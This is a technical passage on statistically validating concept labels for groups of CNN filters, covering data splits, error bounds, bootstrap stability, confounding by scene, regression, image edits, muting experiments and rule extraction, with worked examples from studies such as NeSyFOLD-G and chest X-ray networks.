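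*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ResNet-18. Based only on images that strongly activated one neuron, the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed reasonable. In a separate check, the neuron's activation rate was 0.26 for the first label and 0.98 for the second.

Choosing a threshold carries the same risk. If a researcher tries several values of γ and keeps the one that best separates beds from everything else, the separation will look better than it is. The risk is smaller for groups formed from activations alone. Shuffling the concept labels still gives a valid p-value for these groups, because the grouping never used those labels. But their filters' activations agree partly by chance on the images used to form the group, so the group's norm may be less stable on other images.

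A workable arrangement has three sets of images:

| Set | Images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | The network's training images, without masks | Form groups, rescale norms, set activation thresholds |
| Choosing | Half of the annotated images | Choose scores, cut-offs and one label per group |
| Confirming | The other half | Test each chosen label once and report its effect size |

Only the last two sets need masks, so the grouping uses no annotated images. Ideally, the network wasn't trained on any annotated images. Photographs of the same room belong in the same set, and rare concepts should appear in both annotated sets. The split also reduces the number of final tests from 51,200 to 512, which loosens the Bonferroni threshold to about one in 10,000. If a label fails, the group stays unlabelled, because testing the second-best label on the same images would mean using the confirming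 set to choose labels.

Dalal and colleagues' 2026 study comes close to this. They used 70 per cent of the images to select neurons and find labels, and the other 30 per cent to confirm them. They set the ranges for their image measurements using all the images, which is a small data leak, but the effect is probably slight because these ranges don't depend on the neurons' activations.

Selection bias can also return after the data have been split properly. In the 2024 error-margin study by Dalal and colleagues, the false-alarm rate was significantly lower on ADE20K than on web images in 72 of 132 comparisons, when about seven would be expected by chance. They then ran a second test on only the significant comparisons and obtained a p-value of 0.0000006. The second test adds no evidence, because they had already picked those comparisons for showing a difference.

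### How far a score can be from its true value

A significant association can still have an unreliable score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score measured on a sample of images can be from its value over all images of that kind. For one concept, the error stays within these bounds with probability at least 1 − δ:

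| Score | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) |
| AUC | √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)) |
| IoU | √(ln(2/δ) / (2u)) |

Here n is the number of images, ρ is the share of them that show the concept, and u is the number in which the group is active, the concept is present, or both. The paper's main table defines the quantities behind u as fractions, but the formula needs counts, which the appendix uses. Dividing δ by the number of concepts lets the formula cover them all at once.

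With 100 concepts and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, and ln(2/0.0005) is 8.29. For 1,000 images and a concept in 20 per cent of them, the AUC bound is √(8.29 / (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000)) = 0.16. For a concept in 1 per cent of them, it is √(8.29 / (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000)) = 0.65. A measured AUC of 0.92 would then show only that the true value is above 0.27, which does not rule out the chance level of 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 2,600 images for the common concept and 42,000 for the rare one.

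These are worst-case figures. For an unrelated group, the usual normal approximation gives an error about half as large. The number of comparisons has little effect because the bound depends on it only through its logarithm. Covering all 51,200 pairs instead of 100 raises the bound for the common concept only from 0.16 to 0.21.

Yan and colleagues also simulated a neuron that is active for 5 per cent of images. They drew 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. For a concept in 5 per cent of images, accuracy had the smallest errors, followed by AUC, while IoU, concept share and coverage had larger ones. For a concept in 0.1 per cent of images, accuracy still had the smallest errors, but AUC and coverage had much larger errors than IoU and concept share.

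Accuracy is still not a good score for labelling. In the rare-concept simulation, the neuron is active for nine in ten images that show the concept, and its accuracy is 0.951. An unrelated neuron that is active equally often would score 0.949. The small errors for IoU and concept share are also less impressive than they look, because the true value of both scores is only 0.018, and an error of 0.01 would be more than half of that.

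In a second simulation, Yan and colleagues chose the apparent best of 1,000 concepts of varying frequency and measured how far its true score fell below the highest true score available. For every score, this shortfall shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many images. The AUC improved faster on real output neurons of an ImageNet classifier than on synthetic data. They suggest this is because those neurons separate their classes especially well.

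### Labels that change with the images

Error bounds don't show directly whether another set of images would have produced another label. Yan and colleagues measure this with a bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by resampling the existing one:

1. Draw as many images as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on this sample and record the winning label.
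3. Repeat, typically 100 times.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If a group's label is "bedside table" in 62 runs, "lamp" in 27, "bed" in 8 and "wall" in 3, the set contains the first three. The set is more informative than "bedside table" alone because it shows that the group responds to something near the bed that can't be identified from these images.

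The network processes each image only once, so the extra work is modest. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30 per cent to the computing time. Yan and colleagues compared it with Network Dissection on three networks:

| Network | Method | Average share of runs won by the top label | Average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.1 |
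| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |

Network Dissection was more stable on the first two networks, perhaps because it uses the location of the response as well as its strength. But on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the method's top label ranked first in barely a quarter of the runs, so stability needs measuring for each network. A stable label can also be wrong. If the masks have no label for tiles, filters that respond to tiles could be labeled "wall" in every run.

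Yan and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right label, but it needs correcting. Let K be the number of runs, k the number that chose a label in the set, and p the probability that a single run chooses a wrong label. C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. The main text has

P(right label in set) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to K − k − 1

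The proof in the appendix ends with the same sum but with p and 1 − p swapped. Neither version gives a sensible guarantee when the set contains every label. In that case k = K, so the sum has no terms and the guarantee is zero, although the right label is certain to be in the set.

The argument behind the formula implies that the sum in the main text should run from 0 to k − 1. If the right label is missing from the set, all k runs that chose a label in the set were wrong, so the set must contain the right label whenever fewer than k runs are wrong. With 100 runs, k = 95 and p = 0.1, the guaranteed probability that the set contains the right label is 0.02 under the main text's version, practically 0 under the appendix's, and practically 1 under the corrected one.

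Even the corrected figure is far too high, because the sum is valid only if the runs are independent, and they all resample the same images. If lamps are badly photographed in that dataset, most of the runs will produce the same error. Without independence, the guarantee falls to 1 − pK/k, or 0.89 in this example.

The value of p is also a difficulty, because it comes from the error bounds, which apply to new images rather than resampled ones, and depends on how far the right label's score is ahead of the others. For a concept in 20 per cent of 1,000 images, with 100 candidates and a lead of 0.2 in AUC, the bound on p is above 1 and so gives no guarantee. With 10,000 images and a lead of 0.1, the bound is 0.07. For most annotated datasets, the bootstrap is better used to describe how much the label varies than to provide coverage probabilities.

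If only three images show a concept, about 5 per cent of the resampled datasets will contain none of them, so its label can't be chosen in those runs. Nested labels can also split the runs. If "bathtub" is chosen in 50 runs and "clawfoot bathtub" in 45, the group's general subject is stable and only the level of detail is uncertain.

The procedure also keeps the groups fixed. To test the grouping, a researcher could resample the images used to form the groups and regroup the filters in each run. With NeSyFOLD-G, the researcher can match groups across runs by their central filters, even when the other members change.

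## Separating a concept from its usual surroundings

A label can name the wrong object even if it remains significant after every correction for multiple tests and ranks first in every bootstrap run. Bathtubs, toilets and tiles appear in the same rooms, so a filter group that detects one of them is associated with all three. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here the type of room, affects both the group's activity and the chance of seeing the object.

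Objects can confound one another in the same way. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search of a vision transformer for concepts that are active on the same images. The search linked graffiti to freight cars and bird feeders to hummingbirds. A filter group that responded only to graffiti could easily get the label "freight car".

### The room data, split by scene

Suppose that the 1,000 images in the bathtub example are 500 bathrooms and 500 bedrooms, and that every bathtub, every toilet and every active image is in the bathrooms. These are the counts for the bathrooms alone:

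| | Bathtub | No bathtub | Toilet | No toilet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 120 | 60 | 144 | 36 |
| Inactive | 80 | 240 | 256 | 64 |

Leaving out the bedrooms changes only one count for each object, the number of inactive images without it:

| | All rooms | Bathrooms only |
|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | (120 × 740) / (60 × 80) = 18.5 | (120 × 240) / (60 × 80) = 6.0 |
| Toilet | (144 × 564) / (36 × 256) = 8.8 | (144 × 64) / (36 × 256) = 1.0 |

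The bathtub's odds ratio is 6.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.0 to 9.0. The group is therefore more often active in bathrooms with a bathtub than in those without, so it does more than distinguish bathrooms from bedrooms. It could still be responding to something that appears alongside bathtubs, such as shower curtains.

Among the bathroom images, toilets appear in 80 per cent of those that activate the filter group and 80 per cent of those that don't, which gives an odds ratio of 1.0. The group's association with toilets came entirely from comparing bathrooms with bedrooms, so it isn't evidence for the label "toilet". But the odds ratio doesn't prove that the group doesn't respond to toilets, because a second object can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one.

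### Pooling the scenes

A real dataset has many types of scene, most of them with too few images for a separate test. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard tool in medical statistics, combines them. For each scene type i with nᵢ images, let a be the number of active images with the concept, b active without it, c inactive with it and d inactive without it. The pooled odds ratio is

OR = Σ(aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ)

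For bathtubs, the bathrooms add 57.6 to the numerator of the pooled odds ratio and 9.6 to its denominator, and the bedrooms add nothing to either. If there were also 100 hotel suites with counts of 10, 10, 20 and 60, they would add 6 and 2, and the ratio would be 63.6 / 11.6 = 5.5. The accompanying test compares the number of active images that contain the concept with the number expected within each scene. For bathtubs in the original bathrooms, these numbers are 120 and 72, which gives a chi-squared statistic of about 83. For toilets, both numbers are 144, so the statistic is zero.

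The pooled figure assumes that the odds ratio is similar in every scene type. If a group responds to lamps in bedrooms and to their absence in kitchens, the two effects can cancel out. The method also needs scene types where the concept is present in some images and absent in others. If every bathroom had a bathtub and no other room did, there would be nothing to compare. The scene labels also have to be specific enough, because a "bathroom" class that mixes public toilets with hotel bathrooms reintroduces the confounding.

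There is a less obvious problem. People may call a room a bathroom because it has a bathtub or a toilet, in which case the bathrooms that lack one will usually have the other. These invented counts agree with all the totals above:

| Bathroom contains | Images | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub and toilet | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Bathtub only | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Toilet only | 280 | 60 | 21% |
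| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0% |

A toilet raises the share of active images by 25 percentage points in bathrooms with a bathtub and by 21 in those without. The overall odds ratio for toilets is still 1.0, because toilets are less common in bathrooms with a bathtub (60 per cent) than in those without (93 per cent), so the bathtub's effect cancels the toilet's.

### Regression on all the concepts at once

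Regression deals with this by estimating each concept's contribution while holding the others fixed:

group norm = b₀ + b₁ × bathtub + b₂ × toilet + … + error

When the active-or-inactive column replaces the norm, the regression on the 500 bathrooms gives coefficients of 0.48 for the bathtub and 0.24 for the toilet. So the group does respond more when a toilet is present, but the increase is about half as large as for a bathtub. Adding a column for each type of scene lets one regression cover all the rooms.

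Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, applied a version of this to single neurons and filters. They average each activation map to one number, regress it on many concepts with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, then build a formula of at most ten concepts. For one filter in a ResNet-50, the formula began 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. All three usually appear on snow, so the formula would fit a snow detector about as well as a detector of winter sports equipment. The method could use a group norm in place of the filter's average activation without any other change.

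In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how far a joint analysis reduces false credit. They trained small networks on artificial images, so that they knew which concepts mattered, and then measured the importance assigned to concepts that didn't matter but were correlated with ones that did. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, this importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with a linear probe, which checks one concept at a time, and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON, their own method.

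ICON is designed for a whole layer, but a group norm is a single number. When Rane and colleagues analysed a single output value, an ordinary regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 versus 0.15). This suggests that a table of activations and standard software may be enough to analyse a group norm.

They also showed that the probing dataset can create a false result by itself. They took a VGG-16 trained to classify skin lesions on images without a certain microscope artefact, then tested it on images where the artefact was increasingly common in melanomas. The probe's score for the artefact rose to as much as 12 per cent of the total, while ICON's score stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers.

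Regression assumes that the concepts' effects are additive and that the list includes every concept that matters. If tiles aren't labelled, regression attributes their effect to the labelled concepts that usually appear with them. Correlated concepts also make the estimates less precise. With two concepts, a correlation of r multiplies each coefficient's standard error by 1 / √(1 − r²), which is 1.15 at r = 0.5 and 7.1 at r = 0.99. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a similar pattern for probes, which identified concepts steadily until the correlation between pairs passed 0.5.

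If two concepts never occur apart, regression can't separate them. Coefficients of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 all make the same predictions. Software may still report one of these answers, and a penalty that favours short formulas will often keep one concept and drop the other. ICON always gives the shared part to whichever concept has the larger weight. This keeps the list of concepts short, but it is a convention and could easily credit the wrong object. It is safer to merge such a pair into one column, "bathtub or shower curtain", and label the group accordingly.

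### Shuffling within scenes

The permutation test from the previous section can also control for scene type by swapping concept lists only between images of the same scene type. For toilets, ordinary shuffling gives an average of 72 active images with a toilet, so the real count of 144 seems high. But shuffling within scenes gives an average of exactly 144. For bathtubs, shuffling within scenes raises the average from 36 to 72, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the real count of 120 is still far outside the range expected by chance.

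This works with any score, including the correlation of norms with area, and still corrects for the number of pairs. It assumes that images of one scene type are interchangeable. Because whole rows move together, toilets stay paired with bathtubs, so the test removes confounding by scene but not by other objects in the room. Small classes are a practical problem because a scene type with one image can't be shuffled, and merging it with similar types makes the classes coarser.

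NeSyFOLD-G, INVERT and the Concept Induction studies use neither this test nor the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel method.

### Looking at where the activity falls

Masks can separate concepts that a table of whole images cannot, because two objects that always share a room still occupy different pixels. Suppose a bathtub fills 20 per cent of an image and contains 60 per cent of the group's activity, while a toilet fills 5 per cent and contains 5 per cent. Dividing each object's share of activity by its share of area, as in the earlier car wheel example, gives 3 for the bathtub and 1 for the toilet.

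*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a context score for single filters. The score is the share of a filter's activity, or of its contribution to the output, that lies outside the object's mask or bounding box, averaged over images. The bathtub in the example would have a context score of 0.4.

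They compared activation maps with heatmaps that trace a particular detection back to the pixels that contributed to it. To check both, they replaced backgrounds with noise or flat colour and measured how much each filter's contribution changed. Context scores from raw activation maps correlated with this measure at 0.65, nearly as well as the heatmaps' 0.69. But the raw scores were too high, and were typically off by 36 to 48 percentage points, compared with 16 to 20 for the heatmaps. One reason is that a filter for giraffe skin responds to every giraffe in the picture, and all but the one being explained count as background. Masks that cover every giraffe avoid this error. Even so, a context score from activation maps is better for ranking groups than for stating how much of a group's response is due to the surroundings.

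A location check relies on a filter responding at the location of whatever triggers it. This is only roughly true in late layers, where receptive fields are wide. The check also doesn't work for concepts without an outline, such as "bathroom".

### Removing or moving the object

The most direct test is to change the picture. A researcher erases the bathtub, fills the gap with an image generator and measures the group norm again. Four versions of one scene separate the object from the room, here with invented norms:

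| | With bathtub | Without bathtub |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 12 | 5 |
| Bedroom | 9 | 2 |

The bathtub adds 7 in either room, and the bathroom adds 3 with or without it.

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) used masks to remove objects from photographs and tested an image classifier based on VGG-19. For each object, they compared the classifier's score for that object after removing it with the scores after removing something else. The score should be lowest when the object itself is removed. In 34 per cent of cases, that score was higher than at least one of the others, and in 24 per cent it was higher than their average. Training on edited images reduced these figures to 25 and 14 per cent without lowering the classifier's overall precision.

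They also report that a segmentation network outlined pavements with an IoU of 0.67 in street photographs with cars and 0.40 in those without. This gap is weaker evidence because streets without cars may differ in other ways. Dreyer and colleagues give a cleaner example, though it is a single case. A detector recognised a frisbee in an image with a dog but missed it after they erased the dog.

Removing one accompanying object at a time can understate the effect of the surroundings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a test with generated pictures of things that ResNet50v2 and VGG-16 wrongly associate with oxen. The networks' "ox" scores distinguished these pictures from pictures of real oxen less well, especially when a generated picture combined several of these things.

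The opposite edit keeps the object and changes the background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) used segmentation masks to cut out objects and paste them onto other scenes. They tested combinations of filters, learned as in Net2Vec, for 70 object classes from two datasets in seven networks, including VGG-16. On indoor backgrounds, the IoU was 8 per cent higher for cats and 20 per cent lower for aeroplanes than on the average background.

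Some differences have causes other than an object's usual surroundings. Engine rooms and similar scenes lowered the IoU for almost every object, probably because they are cluttered. The paper also warns about animals on roads, but in its Net2Vec results the IoU for red foxes on roads fell by only 0.9 per cent. Potted plants did worst in gardens, where the background may well contain plants that the pasted mask doesn't mark.

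Schwalbe and colleagues then relearned the filter weights from objects pasted onto random backgrounds. If the bias disappears, it came from the images used to define the concept, but if it remains, it may lie in the network. The new weights did clearly better on unfamiliar backgrounds and little or no worse on the original photographs. One new background per image was enough. NeSyFOLD-G's groups have no learned weights, so pasting objects onto new backgrounds would test only the groups' labels.

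All edits assume that nothing else changed, which is never quite true:

- A black rectangle is itself an unusual thing for a network to see. *What Do They See?* (2026) prefers realistic filling for this reason.
- The filling adds content of its own, as *What is Missing?* (2026) points out. Replacing a bathtub with tiled wall adds tiles.
- The image generator may have habits that affect the result. The researchers behind *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated their edits with a very different generator, and their main finding held.
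- Traces of the object may remain, such as its reflection in a mirror. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), annotators rated a sample of edits on whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone and whether the rest was intact.

A control edit helps with the first three. If replacing an equally large patch of bare wall lowers the norm from 12 to 11.5, the editing itself may account for half a point of any drop. Large objects remain difficult because the generator has to fill in most of the picture, so Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that filled less than 30 per cent of the image.

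### When the surroundings belong in the label

A network trained to recognise scenes can benefit from combining a bathtub, a toilet and tiles into one signal, so a group of filters that does this is not a faulty bathtub detector. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, concludes that context helps computer vision systems identify objects and avoid both false alarms and misses. Networks also seem to use context more where it is more reliable. In the data that Dreyer and colleagues used, 97 per cent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appeared with a surfboard. Silencing the filters for people affected surfboard detections more than silencing the filters for surfboards affected detections of people.

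If a group of filters represents a scene, adjusting for the scene can remove the evidence of that. For example, a group that was active in every bathroom and no bedroom should be labelled "bathroom". After the adjustment, it would show no association with anything inside the bathrooms, so a researcher who looked only at the adjusted results would leave it unlabelled.

The invented group falls between "bathtub" and "bathroom". It is active in 60 per cent of bathrooms with a bathtub, 20 per cent of bathrooms without one and no bedrooms. A third of the images that activate it contain no bathtub, but "bathtub" still predicts its activity better than "bathroom" does, with a phi of 0.55 against 0.47. If the regression also finds an effect for toilets, "bathroom fixtures, mainly bathtubs" describes the group better than either word. That label can be tested by pasting a toilet into a bedroom, which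 should activate the group at least weakly.

Edits can't always settle what a group represents. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that image networks may infer a concept from its context even after its pixels are removed. If the norm stays high after the bathtub is erased, the group may be responding to the tiles, or it may represent a bathtub that the rest of the room implies. This distinction hardly matters for predicting when the group is active, but it matters a great deal for using the group to find bathtubs in a showroom.

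A network does not necessarily depend on the surroundings just because many of its filters are associated with them. In 2026, Dalal and colleagues used patches of plant photographs that mostly showed background. Networks trained on the Cassava images could classify such patches with up to 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, while accuracy on Oxford-102 was little better than chance. Yet 28 per cent of the tested pairs of filter and visual feature passed for Oxford-102, and only 19 per cent for Cassava.

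## Checking whether the network uses the labelled groups

A group of filters can detect bathtubs reliably but have little effect on the network's output. In VGG-16, a final pooling step shrinks the last convolutional layer's 512 maps to 7 × 7 cells each, and the next layer multiplies the resulting 25,088 numbers by its weights. If the weights on a group's numbers are close to zero, or if their positive and negative contributions cancel, the group's activity hardly affects the output. Overlap scores and association tests don't measure this effect because they use only the activations and the masks.

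Researchers mainly check whether the network uses a group by switching the group off and seeing whether the network's answers change, or by extracting rules from the activation table and measuring how often their outputs match the network's.

### Muting a group

Muting means setting the outputs of chosen filters to zero. A controlled experiment has five steps:

1. Run held-out images through the network and record its accuracy on each class.
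2. Set every activation map in the group to zero, leave the rest of the network alone, and run the same images again.
3. Record how far the accuracy on each class falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a few hundred random groups of the same size.
5. Compare the real group's drop with the random ones.

Suppose muting an eight-filter "bathtub" group lowers accuracy on bathrooms from 94 to 81 per cent, and the largest drop among 199 random groups is 5 points. The real group ranks first out of 200, so the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. Without the random groups, the 13-point drop would be hard to interpret, because losing any eight filters might do some damage. As in the earlier check on groupings, the random filters should have typical norms similar to those of the real ones.

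Setting a filter's map to zero is reasonable if the filter is often inactive. But if the filter is active in nearly every image, the later layers rarely received a zero from it during training, and accuracy may fall just because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing the map with the filter's average map disturbs the later layers less. Recording the score for the correct class as well as accuracy also helps, because the score can drop from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the prediction.

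The label allows a more specific test. If the network uses the group to detect bathtubs, muting should do the most harm to images that show one. These invented figures fit the drop from 94 to 81 per cent, with 200 bathrooms that have a bathtub and 300 that don't:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms with a bathtub | 97% | 72% | 25 points |
| Bathrooms without one | 92% | 87% | 5 points |

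If both kinds of bathroom had lost 13 points, the network would still depend on the group, but "bathtub" would be a doubtful name for it.

### Why muting can have no effect

Networks can often reach the same answer in several ways. For example, a network might answer "bathroom" based only on whether the combined evidence from its bathtub, toilet and tile groups exceeds 5. If each group contributes 6 for a particular photograph, muting one group leaves 12 and muting two leaves 6, so the answer changes only when all three are muted. A researcher who muted them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used none of them.

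A much larger drop than muting random groups causes is therefore good evidence that the network uses a group, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't. NeSyFOLD-G's groups are especially likely to show a small drop even when the network uses them, because similar filters can remain active in other groups. It makes sense to mute all groups with the same label together, then try pairs of different labels. With twenty labels, there are 190 pairs, which is manageable, but 1,140 sets of three.

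*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a procedure that sets the neurons with the largest weights to zero, holds them there and retrains the rest. The accuracy that the network recovers shows how replaceable those neurons were. It doesn't show how much the network relied on them before retraining, because a network could depend heavily on a group and still learn to work without it.

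### Muting regions of the chest

Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, muted groups of filters in VGG-16 networks that classify chest X-rays. They trained five networks to distinguish pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from healthy chests, and five to distinguish COVID-19 from healthy chests, using about 400 images for each task.

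They had no segmentation masks. But all the X-rays showed the chest from the front, so each organ was in roughly the same place in every image, and they could group filters by where they responded:

1. For each filter, take the ten training images with the highest L1 norms.
2. Combine the filter's activation maps for those images into one normalised map, which the researchers call its fingerprint.
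3. Shrink the fingerprint to 12 × 12 cells, then reduce it to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the fingerprints vary most.
4. Sort the fingerprints with k-means clustering, which assigns each to the nearest of several cluster centres.

Four clusters matched parts of the chest: the mediastinum (the middle of the chest, including the heart), the cardiophrenic region (where the heart meets the diaphragm), the lungs, and the diaphragm with the area below it. But in the pleural effusion networks, 66 per cent of the fingerprints fell into a fifth cluster that matched no clear region. The researchers call this cluster "redundant" and suggest that some of its filters respond to image borders or scattered areas.

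They then muted random filters, muted clusters, and muted everything except chosen clusters:

| Experiment | Pleural effusion | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mute random filters | Accuracy holds until 60–70% are muted | Accuracy holds until 60–70% are muted |
| Mute the mediastinum and cardiophrenic clusters | Accuracy falls to chance | Among the largest losses |
| Mute the unclear cluster | Noticeable drop | Negligible drop |
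| Keep only a few clusters | Mediastinum and lungs give very high accuracy | Cardiophrenic, lungs and diaphragm keep accuracy high |

For pleural effusion, the four anatomical clusters together contain only about a third of the filters. Muting two of these clusters reduced the network's performance to chance, while muting a random set of filters nearly twice the size of all four clusters combined did little harm. The location of a filter's response therefore matters far more than the number of filters muted. The comparison is rough, because the researchers increased the random sets in steps of 10 per cent and did not match them to the clusters in size or typical norm.

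The results also show redundancy. Muting any single cluster never reduced accuracy on pleural effusion to chance, and the network did very well with only the mediastinum and lung clusters. It evidently doesn't need the cardiophrenic cluster when the mediastinum cluster is available, but it performs poorly when both are muted. The researchers suspect that these two clusters hold information about heart failure and fluid that the other filters can't replace.

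The tolerance for random muting may be partly due to training with Elite BackProp, which limits strong activity for each class to a few "elite" filters. Most filters in such a network probably matter little, so an ordinary VGG-16 might lose accuracy sooner. The clusters also show only where filters respond, so a filter that responds over the heart could be detecting its size, its outline or fluid beside it.

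### A COVID-19 rule based on greyness

Ngan and colleagues also extracted rules, which agreed with the COVID-19 networks on 99.7 per cent of images on average. One rule classifies an image as COVID-19 if the image is grey, the area around the lower spine is hazy and the outer lungs are not clear.

The greyness condition came from a filter in the unclear cluster. Its norm was high for sharp images with a black background and low for greyer ones, and it separated the healthy training images from the COVID-19 images well. Greyness is not a symptom of COVID-19. The healthy X-rays came from one collection and the COVID-19 X-rays from another, so greyness probably helps to identify the collection.

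Ngan and colleagues conclude that the network wrongly relied on greyness. Their muting experiment makes this less certain, because muting the whole unclear cluster, including this filter, barely changed accuracy. Other filters may carry the same cue, or the rule learner may have chosen a filter whose activity correlates with the network's answers without influencing them. Making healthy X-rays greyer and checking whether the answers change would help decide between these explanations. Either way, the rule exposed a flaw in the training data that the network's high accuracy had hidden.

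### Weaker responses are not muting

In August 2026, Sen Sarma and colleagues reported "activation suppression" in the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer. The term refers to their comparison of photographs with artificial images, described earlier, and not to a muting experiment, since they didn't switch any neurons off.

Of the 64 neurons, 42 responded more weakly on average to images generated from text alone, and 53 did when the generator also received the photograph. Among the 25 neurons with confirmed labels, the counts were 16 and 21. These counts include every drop, even one of 0.003, the smallest in the second comparison. About half of the neurons would show some drop even if the two kinds of image had the same effect.

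Another of the study's tests exaggerates the difference. The researchers took the neurons that a photograph activated to at least 80 per cent of their maximum, then counted how many of them the artificial version also activated that strongly. The average fell from 0.80 neurons per image to 0.06 for the text-only versions and 0.16 for the others. But because the photograph determined which neurons to include, the count for the artificial version could never be higher, and even a second photograph of the same room would probably produce a drop.

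A fairer test was to count all the strongly active neurons with confirmed labels in each image. Where the counts differed, the photograph had more in 65 per cent of the text-only pairs and 71 per cent of the other pairs. Moderate JPEG compression and mild blur did not fully reproduce the differences, so image quality probably does not fully explain them.

None of these results shows that the network uses those neurons to recognise scenes. To test that, the researchers would have to mute the neurons and measure how the network's answers change.

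### Turning the activation table into a decision tree

Rule extraction leaves the network unchanged. It tests whether a short set of rules can reproduce the network's answers given only which filters or groups are active. The rules' fidelity is how often their answers match the network's.

ERIC learns a decision tree from the network's own answers, including the wrong ones. At each step, it chooses the column that best separates the classes, as measured by the Gini index:

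Gini = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of each class in a branch, so a branch with only one class scores 0 and a branch split evenly between two classes scores 0.5. Suppose the network classifies five of ten images as bedrooms and the other five as bathrooms. A "bed" group is active in all five bedrooms and one bathroom, and a "bathtub" group is active in three bathrooms, including the one where the "bed" group is active.

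| Column | Images where it is active | Images where it is inactive | Average Gini, weighted by branch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 5 bedrooms, 1 bathroom | 4 bathrooms | 0.17 |
| Bathtub | 3 bathrooms | 5 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms | 0.29 |

The tree splits on "bed" first because it has the lower score, then uses "bathtub" to split the six images where "bed" is active. Each path through the tree becomes a rule:

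- If bed and not bathtub, then bedroom.
- If bed and bathtub, then bathroom.
- If not bed, then bathroom.

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on every set of three classes from five kinds of road scene. With the best settings, ERIC's rules were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the network on validation images. The gap ranged from 0.1 points for desert roads, forest roads and highways to 20.8 points for driveways, forest roads and streets. Deeper trees were more accurate and had higher fidelity, but their rules were longer.

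One rule for distinguishing desert roads, forest roads and streets was "LW and not SG, then street". After the researchers named the filters by eye, it became "crowd and not grass, then street", meaning that an image with people and no grass shows a street.

The rule is a poor description of streets in general, but it works here because the network had only three possible answers and people are much less common in pictures of desert and forest roads. It also explains one of the network's mistakes, since both classified a forest scene with people and no grass as a street. A shared mistake is more informative than a shared correct answer, because two good classifiers will often agree just because both are right, but this is a single example.

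### Rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD and NeSyFOLD-G use another rule learner, FOLD-SE-M. It writes general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". For each class, it works roughly as follows:

1. Add conditions that fit many images of the class and few others.
2. Stop when the ratio of wrong images to right ones is below a chosen limit.
3. Treat the wrong images as a new target and learn exceptions that describe them.
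4. Reject rules that cover too few images.

Padalkar and Gupta set the limit in step 2 to 0.8. A rule that starts "bedroom if bed" may therefore match up to 80 wrong images for every 100 bedrooms before its exceptions apply. Reading only the first condition can be very misleading about how the rule works.

The order of the rules matters too, because the program uses the first one that fits. In one rule set, the first rule is "street if building" and the second, which has two exceptions, is "forest road if tree". The program classifies a picture with both trees and a building as a street, so the second rule applies only to pictures with trees, no building and neither exception. A separate program, s(CASP), can list the conditions that led to the answer for a particular image, which is easier to follow than a long rule set.

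### What grouping changed

Padalkar and Gupta compared rules from single filters (NeSyFOLD) with rules from groups (NeSyFOLD-G). They measured the size of each rule set by counting its conditions. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Images | Fidelity, single filters | Fidelity, groups | Size, single filters | Size, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.93 | 0.93 | 28 | 11 |
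| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.85 | 0.87 | 49 | 31 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.94 | 0.94 | 26 | 18 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.83 | 0.83 | 60 | 53 |
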